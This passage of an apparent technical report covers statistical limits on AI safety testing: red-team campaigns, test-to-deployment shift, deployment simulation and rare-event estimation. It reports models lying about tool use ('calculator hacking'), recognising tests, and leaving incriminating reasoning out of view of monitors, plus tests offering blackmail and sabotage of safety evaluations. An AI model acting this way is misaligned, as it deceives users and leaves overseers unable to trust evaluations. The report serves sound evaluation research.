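N is also the number of comparisons needed to find x in a binary search tree, which adds values in the order they arrive and sends each search left or right at every value it reaches. The proof places a bet on each gap and divides the stake equally when a score splits the gap. A score outside the gap leaves the stake unchanged. Each halving lowers the logarithm of the stake by ln 2, so N halvings produce the N ln 2 in the formula.

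For i.i.d. continuous scores, N grows slowly and is about 18 for a typical threshold after 10,000 tests. With λ = 0.1 and R = 9, the lower edge of the band is then 0.030 below the empirical CDF. The gap is 0.0122 for DKW and 0.0270 for the Howard and Ramdas band, which also allows any number of looks but requires i.i.d. scores. The largest N over all thresholds approaches 4.3 ln n.

With a fixed λ, the margin is at least λ/8 however many tests there are. Hultberg and colleagues therefore combine bands for λ = 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, each with its own share of δ. For i.i.d. scores, the width of the combined band shrinks in proportion to √(ln n / n). The best rate for i.i.d. scores is √(ln(ln n) / n), and it is an open question whether a band that allows arbitrary dependence could match it.

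Tied scores don't split a gap twice, so with a five-level rubric N can never exceed 5. With λ = 0.1 and 10,000 tests, the margin is then at most about 0.020, even if the evaluator didn't know the levels beforehand. Like DKW's band, this band stays the same if the evaluator stretches or squeezes the scale. Mineiro and Howard's band lacks this property.

An opponent can still make the new band useless at a chosen point by placing every score in the gap around it. N then equals n, and the half-width is more than 1. This happens at the limit point of the counterexample, where the new band correctly gives no information but the DKW guarantee is false.

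A successful red team can unintentionally cause a milder form of the same problem. At the top of the scale, N is the number of times a score set a new record. A sequence of 10,000 i.i.d. continuous scores has about 10 records, but a team that keeps improving could set hundreds. With 500 records, the margin at the highest score would be about 0.18 even with a suitable λ. So the band is weakest in the tail when the red team is making steady progress. Coarse scores prevent this, because a five-level rubric allows at most five records.

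### Counting campaigns instead of tests

All of these methods describe the campaign that took place. Saying what another red team would find requires several campaigns. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over, so the second team must not read the first team's notes, and the system under test must not retain anything from the first campaign.

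Each campaign can then supply one number, such as its highest score. If the evaluator draws the teams independently from one pool and gives them the same instructions and budget, these numbers are i.i.d., even if each team chose its tests based on earlier results in its own campaign. The earlier methods apply again, with n equal to the number of campaigns.

As with single conversations, the highest score among 59 campaigns is a 95 percent upper limit on the 95 percent quantile of campaign maxima. If none of the 59 campaigns produces a severe failure, the evaluator can conclude with 95 percent confidence that at most about 5 percent of such campaigns would. With only three campaigns, as in Tava's experiment, the highest score is a 95 percent upper limit on the 37 percent quantile, so nearly two thirds of further campaigns could score higher than all three.

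Suppose each of the 59 campaigns consists of 100 tests and none finds a failure. Treating all 5,900 tests as one long adaptive sequence gives an upper limit of 0.05 percent on the average failure probability per test. A single campaign of 5,900 tests without a failure would give the same limit. But only the 59 separate campaigns support a conclusion about a new campaign, since one long campaign may have spent all its tests on an approach that would never have found a failure.

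If the total budget is fixed, running more campaigns makes each one shorter, which gives attackers less time to learn. Tava's attackers needed tens of thousands of attempts to reach their final success rates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the red team's composition, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and access to tools can all change the results. The limit from 59 campaigns therefore applies only to attackers like those in the sample, with the same budget and tools, and not to new kinds of attackers who appear after release.

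A simpler design for automated attackers separates the search from the measurement. The evaluator lets the attacker adapt for as long as useful, freezes it, and then runs it on randomly drawn subjects. The new scores are i.i.d., so an ordinary DKW band is valid for that frozen attacker. Tava's intermediate checks partly followed this design, with each frozen attacker writing eight attacks on each of 26 subjects. If the 26 subjects were a random sample, the half-width would be 0.24, because the subjects are the independent units. This band doesn't show how strong an attacker the next training run would produce.

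### What a campaign without failures is worth

Red-teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that draw a harmful response. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these rates often don't support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack is better, because many comparisons involve different quantities or rely on poor measurements.

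Kaur adds that a high success rate doesn't make a failed attack informative. What matters is how much more often the procedure succeeds against an unsafe model than against a safe one. Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign draws harm from an unsafe model, and q₀ the same probability for an acceptably safe one. If n independent campaigns all find nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

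[ (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀) ]ⁿ

Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds. The rates in the table are illustrations and not measurements.

| Procedure | q₁ | q₀ | Independent trials | Evidence from finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 520 prompts | 0.38 bits |
| Campaign that separates safe from unsafe | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 campaign | 3.17 bits |
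| Campaign that barely separates them | 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 campaigns | 2.92 bits |
| Campaign that succeeds equally against both | 0.9 | 0.9 | any number | 0 bits |

The last three procedures have the same success rate against unsafe models, but the evidence they provide ranges from substantial to none. A single campaign of the second kind reduces the probability that the model is unsafe from 50 to 10 percent. The fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to do the same.

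Unlike the confidence limit from 59 campaigns, this result compares two specific hypotheses and depends on the values of q₁ and q₀. To estimate q₁, Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. Developers often build such models but almost never report how often their red teams succeed against them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone accepts as safe.

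These estimates also take many campaigns. To show with 95 percent confidence that q₁ is at least 0.9, a red team would have to succeed in 29 out of 29 campaigns against the reference model. To show that q₀ is at most 0.1, it would have to fail in another 29 out of 29 against a safe model. With only 10 perfect results on each side, the limits are 0.74 for q₁ and 0.26 for q₀, and a campaign that finds nothing is then worth about 1.5 bits instead of 3.17. An evaluator can reuse the 58 reference campaigns for later models if the red team's methods stay the same and work equally well on those models. Kaur warns that the methods may not work equally well. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the reference model's q₁ overstates the red team's chance of success against it, and finding nothing is weaker evidence than the formula gives.

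## When deployment differs from the test

A test with no failures puts no upper limit on harm in deployment unless some assumption connects the test to deployment. Kaur gives the example of a model that fails in every conversation of one kind and in no others. If that kind makes up one in a million test conversations, 99 percent of tests with 10,000 conversations will contain no failures, and the rule of three will give an upper limit of 0.03 percent on the failure rate. But if the same kind makes up 99 percent of deployed conversations, the model will fail in 99 percent of them.

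The limit of 0.03 percent holds for the test distribution (scores under the evaluator's sampling procedure), but not necessarily for the deployment distribution (scores in real use). A larger test doesn't solve this problem, because the counterexample works for any sample size if the dangerous kind is rare enough in the test. Limits from adaptive testing also need an assumption that connects them to deployment, since they describe only the tests that the red team ran.

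### A maximum difference between the CDFs

Suppose the test and deployment CDFs differ by at most η at every score. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) proves that a valid band for the test distribution, widened by η, is also valid for the deployment distribution. For upper limits on harm, the half-width therefore rises from ε to ε + η. In the running example, η = 0.01 raises it from 0.0122 to 0.0222.

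| Summary | DKW limit for the test | DKW limit for deployment, η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Share above 0.5 | 1.42% | 2.42% |
| 95% quantile | 0 | 0.2 |
| 98% quantile | 0.5 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 0.441 | 0.632 |
| CVaR, worst 2% | 0.846 | 1 |

*Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* shows that if scores run from 0 to M, a gap of η between two CDFs can change CVaR by at most Mη/α. For the worst 5 percent, this bound is 0.2, close to the actual increase of 0.191. For the worst 1 percent, it is 1, the full range of the scores.

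More test data can't reduce this part of the limit. If the sample proportions in the running example were exactly right, the true CVaR for the worst 5 percent in the test would be 0.196, but the limit for deployment would still be 0.396.

An evaluator can justify a value of η by estimating how much of the deployed traffic is new. If 99 percent of deployed conversations follow the test distribution and 1 percent could be anything, the CDFs differ by at most 0.01. The widened band allows for the possibility that every new conversation scores 1.

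An evaluator could also measure the gap for an earlier model that already has both test scores and deployment scores, and assume that the new model's gap is no larger. This works poorly for the tail. With 10,000 scores of each kind and δ = 0.05 split between them, each empirical CDF could be off by as much as 0.0136. Even if the two CDFs matched perfectly, the evaluator could conclude only that η is at most 0.027.

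### A maximum ratio between the probabilities

Suppose instead that no event is more than W times as likely in deployment as in the test. Multiplying any upper limit on a tail probability in the test by W then gives an upper limit for deployment. In the running example, the exact limit on the share of test conversations scoring above 0.5 is 0.29 percent, so with W = 3 at most 0.87 percent of deployed conversations score above 0.5. The table compares this method with adding η to the same exact limits. Each exact limit holds individually with 95 percent confidence.

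| Share of conversations above | Exact limit for the test | Deployment, η = 0.01 | Deployment, W = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.30% | 4.30% | 9.90% |
| 0.2 | 1.18% | 2.18% | 3.54% |
| 0.5 | 0.29% | 1.29% | 0.87% |
| 0.9 | 0.03% | 1.03% | 0.09% |

The ratio suits the tail better because the increase it allows is proportional to the probability in the test. A very small probability stays very small when tripled, whereas adding η allows another 1 percent of conversations to score 1 even if almost none did in the test. With η = 0.01 and W = 3, the ratio gives the smaller limit wherever the test limit is below η/(W − 1), or 0.5 percent.

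Larger tests also help, because when a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the deployment failure rate is about 3W/n. Reaching a given limit therefore takes W times as many conversations as it would if deployment matched the test. To show that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 deployed conversations, an evaluator who assumes W = 3 needs about 900,000 test conversations with no failures.

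For quantiles and CVaR, the evaluator replaces the tail fraction α with α/W, because deployment can make the worst outcomes at most W times as common. If W = 5, the worst 5 percent of deployed conversations can be no worse than the worst 1 percent of test conversations. In the running example, the four exact limits give a CVaR of at most 0.63 for the worst 1 percent of test conversations. CVaR for the worst 5 percent in deployment is therefore also at most 0.63, compared with a limit of 0.24 for the worst 5 percent in the test. If W = 2.5, the deployment limit is 0.45, which is the test limit for the worst 2 percent.

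An evaluator can get a value of W from the mix of topics. Suppose medical questions make up 10 percent of the test and 30 percent of deployed traffic, while all other questions fall from 90 to 70 percent. If the questions within each group are the same in deployment as in the test, and the model treats them the same way, nothing becomes more than 3 times as likely. The evaluator can therefore set W to 3 without knowing which group is more dangerous.

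The assumption is strong, though, because it rules out anything in deployment that could not have happened in the test. If the test has no conversations in Tamil and 1 in 1,000 deployed conversations is in Tamil, no finite W is large enough. The evaluator can handle a small share of new traffic separately by assuming that all of it is harmful. If 0.1 percent of deployed traffic is new and W = 3 for the rest, the limit on the share above 0.5 rises from 0.87 to 0.97 percent.

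### Reweighting the test results

An evaluator who knows how much likelier each kind of conversation is in deployment can correct for the difference instead of assuming the worst. Each conversation i gets a weight wᵢ, its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the test. The reweighted CDF is

F̂(x) = (1/n) × [sum of wᵢ over all conversations that score at most x]

On average over repeated samples, the weighted empirical CDF equals the deployment CDF. A kind of conversation that appears in the test a third as often as in deployment gets a weight of 3, which makes up for the missing ones.

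Suppose that 11 of the 20 conversations that scored above 0.5 in the running example were medical.

| Topic | Test conversations | Share of deployment | Weight | Scores above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 1,000 | 30% | 3 | 11 |
| Other | 9,000 | 70% | 0.78 | 9 |

The weighted count above 0.5 is 11 × 3 + 9 × 0.78, or about 40, so the estimated share in deployment is 0.40 percent instead of 0.20 percent.

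A DKW band around this estimate would not be valid. Chandak and colleagues point out that the steps of the reweighted CDF have unequal heights and need not add up to 1, and that the data may come from several different distributions. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* proves two replacements of constant width. If w_max is the largest possible weight and w₂ is the average squared weight under the test distribution, the half-widths are

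√( 8 w_max² ln(4/δ) / n )

and

4 w_max ln(4/δ)/n + 2√( 2 w₂ ln(4/δ) / n )

In the medical example, w_max is 3 and w₂ is 1.44, so the half-widths are 0.178 and 0.076. Both are too wide to be useful for the worst 5 percent, partly because the formulas' constants are loose. With all weights equal to 1, the first formula gives 0.059, more than four times the two-sided DKW half-width.

Chandak and colleagues use a more flexible method. They choose a list of scores, compute a confidence interval for the reweighted CDF at each one, and divide δ among the intervals. Between the chosen scores, the band relies only on the fact that a CDF never decreases. The evaluator can use any valid confidence interval for an average, including one that is tight in the tail. A five-level rubric needs only four intervals.

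With a few large groups, exact limits are even simpler. In the medical example, the evaluator can give each topic an error probability of 0.025. The limits on the share above 0.5 are then 1.96 percent for medical conversations and 0.19 percent for the others. Weighting them 30 to 70 gives a limit of 0.72 percent for deployment, somewhat tighter than the 0.87 percent from W = 3.

Uneven weights make a sample less informative, because a few conversations dominate the estimate. By a standard rule of thumb, the effective sample size is n/w₂, or about 6,900 for the 10,000 conversations in the example. If medical questions had made up 1 percent of the test and 50 percent of deployment, their weight would have been 50 and the effective sample size would have been about 400.

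The loss is far worse when the weights have to correct for a change of model. Chandak and colleagues designed their method to predict how a new decision rule would perform from records of an old one. Each record's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its steps. If the average squared ratio is 1.1 at each of 100 independent steps, w₂ is about 13,800, and 10,000 records have an effective sample size below one. A language model generates hundreds of tokens in a reply, so reweighting an old model's replies to predict a new model's behavior is rarely practical. Hultberg and colleagues extend their band for adaptive data to weights with no known maximum, which removes a technical restriction but can't restore the lost information.

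### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI avoids the problem by generating new replies. In what Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation, the evaluator cuts off each real conversation with the current model after a user's message and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Automatic graders count the bad replies, and after release the same graders count bad replies in real traffic. Anyone with access to both counts can then check how accurate the forecast was.

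OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) is the best available test of whether results before release carry over to deployment. It covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and 20 categories of bad behavior, from disallowed sexual content to lying about tool use. It reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

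The large errors matter more for an upper limit. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in bad replies per 100,000.

| Category | Forecast | Rate after release | Rate divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
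| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 0.7 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have done a search. Sampling error can't explain why the forecast was so low. The simulation used about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2, so a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 means about three cases. The exact 95 percent upper limit for three cases in 200,000 is 3.9 per 100,000, a ninth of the real rate.

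These figures also show how the two kinds of assumption would have performed. Multiplying every forecast by W = 3 would have covered 17 of the 20 categories, with emotional reliance just outside. Covering all 20 would have required W = 21. Adding η = 0.002 to every forecast would have covered all 20, including calculator hacking, because the largest absolute shortfall was 195 per 100,000, for fabricated facts. But that addition is 200 per 100,000, which is 54 times the real rate for self-harm.

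Williams and colleagues separated two possible causes of error. They measured the effect of the simulated environment by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and comparing the results with its real replies. They measured the effect of changing prompts by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated replies in conversations from the GPT-5.2 period with those in conversations from its own period. The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfectly simulated environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

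That is encouraging, because an evaluator can fix a simulator but can't control what users ask. The team suspects that the main fault was a sampling system that differed from the one in production, and has since corrected it. The same model answering the same kinds of prompts behaved differently because of the software around it. Other evaluators could miss this kind of shift, since most of them think of deployment shift as a change in users.

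A forecast that simply repeated GPT-5.2's rates did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss on the preregistered measure was no lower. The worst underestimate from repeating the old rates would have been roughly fivefold, for extremism, which is smaller than the simulation's worst. But the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer deciding whether to release a model cares most about those changes, so the simulation is still worth running.

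Only the first of the two sets of GPT-5.4 forecasts was registered before the model's release. The team registered the second six weeks later, after improving the simulator but before anyone had looked at the outcomes. The data also exclude business customers, conversations with file attachments and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. If those users behave differently, the results don't cover them.

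Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's traffic, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is surprisingly good for prompts written for much older models. But WildChat's users were also talking to OpenAI models, so the method may work less well for other companies.

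Agents are harder to replay because their tools change things outside the conversation. For coding agents, the team had a language model imitate the tools' responses. A second model, asked to tell simulated runs from real ones, picked the simulated run as real 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the imitator the original run, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With the improved simulator, GPT-5.4's simulated rates of misconduct were also close to its real ones, though realistic runs don't guarantee correct failure rates.

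### Benchmark prompts and real traffic

Most published safety tests use fixed benchmarks instead of real conversations. Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, the benchmark prompts averaged 0.18 or 0.19 when compared with each other, depending on the method, but only about 0.055–0.057 when compared with the real queries.

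The gap confirms that these benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. It doesn't provide a value for η or W, because two prompts can share few words and get equally safe answers, or differ by one word and get very different ones. It also doesn't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks, which their designers wanted to imitate. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

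A developer might reply that a benchmark of hostile prompts is harder than deployment, so a limit for the benchmark is also a limit for deployment. This assumption is legitimate, and it requires the benchmark's CDF to be at or below the deployment CDF at every score. OpenAI's data suggest that it often holds by a wide margin. GPT-5.4 gave disallowed violent content 16.9 percent of the time on OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, about 1,200 times its rate in real traffic.

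But a limit 1,200 times too high is of little use, and the excess varies. For sexual content, the limit was about 60 times too high. When real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the challenging prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7 of 13 cases, about the same as chance, while deployment simulation predicted it correctly in 12. An evaluator can't safely conclude from an improved benchmark score that deployed behavior has improved.

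### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently in a test than in deployment because it recognizes the test, even if the prompts are similar to real ones. Suppose it recognizes a share r of test conversations, never misbehaves in those, and otherwise acts as it would in deployment. The deployment failure rate is then the test failure rate divided by 1 − r, so recognition alone makes W equal to 1/(1 − r). The evaluator should double the limit if r is 0.5, and the test gives no limit if r is 1.

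Recent models can recognize most ordinary tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own behavior and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from six groups of standard tests as tests, and 5.38 percent of those from real use. At 98.9 percent, the formula gives a factor of about 90.

That figure is pessimistic, because a model that recognizes a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, let alone act on it. GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 26.8 percent of its written reasoning in the tests of scheming, but in only 0.018 percent in real use. Across the test scenarios, the rate ranged from 0 in several to 43.7 percent in one about sabotaging a safety evaluation. A single value of r for a whole test suite could therefore badly understate the correction for the most serious behavior.

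The problem persists in newer models. Forkast reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research found awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Under the simple model above, that rate would give a factor of 1.7. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists this awareness as a limitation of its alignment results, and adds that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning.

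Much of a model's awareness that it is being tested can be absent from its written reasoning. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also looked for signs of this awareness in the model's internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne summarizes the results and reports signs of awareness in about 29 percent of transcripts. Of the conversation turns, 6.5 percent showed awareness only internally, 0.8 percent only in the text and 0.3 percent in both. Someone reading the text alone would have missed about six in seven of the turns with clear signs.

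Developers sometimes decide that a test is no longer worth reporting in full, as Anthropic did with Claude Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). The tests gave the model opportunities for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, and it often wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to represent the model's behavior in real situations of that kind. A confidence band around those scores would have been valid only for behavior on the test.

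Replaying real conversations makes models considerably less likely to recognize a test. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.12 percent of its simulated conversations as tests, slightly less than the 5.38 percent for real ones. OpenAI used the same approach for GPT-6 Astra, replaying more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is better evidence than a result from an artificial scenario, but Astra is also better at leaving incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, which could have hidden some cases from the monitor.

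### Changes after release

Even a perfect simulation of last month's traffic may not describe next month's. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates of bad behavior and found that the typical variation within one model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Some of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI's updates to its system prompts. A limit based on one week isn't guaranteed to hold in the following weeks.

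If the change is gradual, an evaluator can try to extrapolate. Chandak and colleagues assume that the CDF at each score follows a smooth curve over time and fit that curve to past data. They tested this on a simulated recommendation system in which users' interests drifted, using 1,000 episodes to predict the next one. As the drift sped up, the bands that ignored it failed to contain the new CDF. The bands that allowed for it were wider and more accurate, but their coverage is only approximate and depends on the trend continuing.

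Attackers are unlikely to change the mix of prompts gradually. Suppose a jailbreak has a probability of one in a million in the test, but then someone posts it on a popular forum and it makes up 1 percent of traffic. Its probability has risen 10,000-fold, so an evaluator who assumed W = 3 no longer has a guarantee. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra partly address new attacks, since half of the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests came from an automated attacker that had not contributed to Astra's training data. A good result there is evidence that the defenses work against more than the attacks they were built for. But OpenAI chose that attacker, and people outside the company may come up with different attacks.

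Both the system and its users can change between testing and deployment. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of one underlying model with several sets of safeguards. An early version without the separate biological filters rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards also refused them all. A confidence band from the early version would have described a system that the public never used. This change made the model safer, but a late change to reduce unnecessary refusals could make it less safe.

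### Which assumptions data can check

Some of these assumptions are open to checking before release, others only afterward, and some never completely.

| Assumption | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Topic shares used as weights | Yes, for an earlier model's traffic | Yes |
| The test environment matches production | Yes, by replaying a model already in use | Yes |
| The CDFs differ by at most η | Only for earlier models | Yes, within sampling error |
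| Common events are at most W times likelier | Only for earlier models | Yes, within sampling error |
| Events absent from both samples are at most W times likelier | No | No |
| Future users and attackers resemble present ones | No | Only in hindsight |

Earlier models provide less evidence than they appear to. Williams and colleagues made 60 forecasts, but these cover only three changes of model, and the 20 forecasts for one release share the same simulator and traffic. The independent unit is the release, so even if future releases come from the same pool, the largest error so far is as weak a guide to future errors as the highest score from three red-team campaigns is to future scores. A value of W based on these errors is a reasonable judgment, but it doesn't have 95 percent confidence.

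For rare events, the ratio is nearly impossible to verify. If a failure never happens in the test but happens once in 100,000 deployed conversations, W is infinite, yet a sample of 10,000 deployed conversations will usually not include the failure. The team calculated that its audit of a much larger sample, about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4's deployment, should find any new kind of misbehavior above roughly 2.9 cases per 100,000. This assumes that there are at most ten new kinds and that the audit never misses one with ten or more cases in the sample. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behavior rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

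Once a model is in use, an evaluator can avoid η and W by drawing a band from deployed conversations. A random sample of 10,000 conversations, with no more than one from each user, gives a band with the usual half-width of 0.0122 that describes real use during the period sampled. A developer can release the model first to a randomly chosen group of users to get such a sample early, while fewer people are at risk. This group should represent ordinary users well, but not attackers who wait for the full release or need time to find a weakness.

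## Estimating events too rare to appear in the sample

If a random sample of 10,000 deployed conversations contains no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 0.03 percent, and no distribution-free method can lower it. Some failures matter at far lower rates. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, calculate that measuring a probability of one in a billion with a standard error of 10 percent takes about 100 billion ordinary outputs. An evaluator who can't generate that many has to use other information, such as the model's own token probabilities or how often it misbehaves mildly, and this requires an assumption that the DKW inequality does not need.

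### Sampling from a model that fails more often

In importance sampling, the evaluator draws replies from an altered model that gives bad answers more often, then corrects for the alteration. This is possible because a language model assigns a known probability to every reply it could write. For a fixed prompt, let p(x) be the probability of reply x under the original model and q(x) its probability under the altered one. From k replies drawn from the altered model, the estimated probability of harm is

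p̂ = (1/k) × [sum of p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over the harmful replies]

The formula is the same as for reweighting from test to deployment, but here the evaluator creates the mismatch on purpose and can compute the weights exactly.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 replies, and the altered model makes every harmful reply 3,000 times more likely, so 30 percent of its replies are harmful. Each harmful reply then has a weight of 1/3,000. A sample of 500 from the altered model would contain about 150 harmful replies, and the estimate would be 150 × (1/3,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 7 percent of the true value. Sampling the original model directly would take about 2.1 million replies to be as precise, and 95 percent of direct samples of 500 would contain no harmful reply.

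Real alterations don't raise all harmful replies equally. Yang and colleagues split the variance into two parts:

Var(p̂) = (μ²/k) × [ (1 − r)/r + D/r ]

Here μ is the true probability of harm, and r is the share of the altered model's replies that are harmful. D is the chi-square divergence, which measures how unevenly the alteration has raised the probabilities of different harmful replies. In the example, D is 0 and the standard error is 7 percent. If D were 10, the standard error would be 27 percent.

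Angell and colleagues used this method on five open models with 313 harmful requests. They built each altered model by changing the original's internal activity, and used a tenth of the requests to choose the version that gave the most stable estimates. The results generally agreed with brute-force estimates from 10,000 ordinary replies, but took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

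The brute-force check is weakest for the rarest harms. At a true probability of 1 in 10,000, many brute-force samples would contain no harmful reply, and the comparison left out requests whose samples contained none. Even ten harmful replies in 10,000 give a 95 percent confidence interval for the true probability of 0.00048 to 0.0018. For one request to Phi-4, the importance-sampling estimate was 5 in a trillion, too small to confirm by direct sampling. The importance-sampling method also requires access to the model's weights, so most outside evaluators can't use it on closed models.

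Each estimate applies to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For a request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million with the original wording to 0.19 with the worst paraphrase.

A claim about all prompts requires a sample of prompts, and the size of that sample limits how rare a failure the evaluator can rule out. Even if an evaluator knew that each of 10,000 random prompts had zero probability of failure, the upper confidence limit on the share of all prompts that always fail would still be 0.03 percent.

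### When the altered model misses a kind of harm

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in plain English with probability 1 in 100,000 and in a cipher with probability 9 in 100,000. The altered model gives the English version 30 percent of the time but the cipher version only once in 10 million replies. A sample of 500 replies from the altered model would contain about 150 harmful ones, almost certainly all in English, so the estimate would be about 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true probability.

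Nothing in the sample would reveal the error. All 150 weights are equal, so the calculated standard error is small and the effective sample size is at its maximum. Yang and colleagues warn that the effective sample size can stay high even when the altered model badly underrepresents kinds of harm that are missing from the sample.

Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that the estimate is right on average over repeated samples, but a single estimate can still be far off. Here, about one sample in 20,000 would include a cipher reply. That reply would have a weight of 900, and the estimated probability would be 1.8, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. The average is correct only because these rare overestimates balance thousands of estimates that are ten times too low.

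Yang and colleagues tested their version of importance sampling on rare events with known probabilities, mostly the appearance of a particular token somewhere in the output. The probability of such an event can be estimated precisely from ordinary outputs. At each position in an output, the evaluator records the probability that the token comes next, and adds up these probabilities until the token appears or the output ends. The average of this sum over many outputs equals the probability that the token appears at all, so every output is informative even if none contains the token.

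The tests covered more than 300 events and two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. For token events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after counting the training of the altered model. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95 percent of estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth.

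That is impressive for events so rare, but the method is easier to apply to a token than to a harm. The training needs a signal that is high for every important form of the event. A token's own probability provides that signal, but for an event like "the agent deletes important data", someone has to think of a signal that covers all the ways an agent could do this. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover the ones that the signal leaves out.

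An evaluator can restore a guarantee by flipping a fair coin for each reply to choose between the original and altered models. No weight can then exceed 2, so limits for bounded averages, such as Gaffke's, are valid. But only replies from the original model can reveal a kind of harm that the altered model never produces. With 500 replies in total, the guaranteed limit therefore can't fall below 1.2 percent, twice the limit from 500 replies from the original model with no failures.

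### Reaching a rare event in stages

Sequential Monte Carlo methods express a small probability as a product of larger ones. An evaluator could use them to estimate how often a random prompt produces a reply of at least 20,000 tokens.

1. The evaluator runs 1,000 random prompts and finds that the longest tenth of the replies have at least 500 tokens.
2. They keep those 100 prompts and make small random changes to them, accepting a changed prompt only if its reply still has at least 500 tokens. This takes 900 more replies and gives 1,000 prompts that all pass the 500-token mark. The longest tenth of these replies have at least 2,000 tokens.
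3. They repeat the process from the 2,000-token mark with another 900 replies. Of the resulting 1,000 prompts, 100 draw replies of at least 20,000 tokens.

The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, from 2,800 replies. If the prompts within each stage were independent, the standard error would be about 16 percent of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about 37,000 replies to be as precise. For a probability of one in a million, six stages would take 5,500 replies, and direct sampling would take over 18 million for the same relative error. The real gain is smaller because the changed prompts resemble the ones they came from and so are not independent.

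This version is called subset simulation. Eshra and colleagues use it in RARETRAP, which needs only a model's replies, not its weights. Its prompts are artificial. A list of 200 random numbers determines 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a second model, the surrogate, so small changes to the numbers make small changes to the prompt.

The experiments measured runaway length and extreme repetition in ten open-weight models, and only runaway length in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each estimate used between 200 and 3,700 replies. In 16 of the 40 tests of open-weight models, the behavior was so common that no further stages were needed after the first 200 replies. The table gives some results for replies of at least 20,000 tokens, all with the same surrogate.

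| Model | Estimated share of prompts | Replies used |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 200 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.8% | 1,900 |
| GPT-5.4 (extra-high reasoning effort) | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% | 2,800 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 0.13% | 2,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (high reasoning effort) | 0.034% | 3,700 |

For Claude, the cutoffs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the fourth sample, 33.5 percent of replies reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of a reply that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 0.0335 percent. The provider's safety filter blocked 73 percent of the original random prompts but only about 30 percent of those in the last stage, because the procedure favored prompts that passed the filter.

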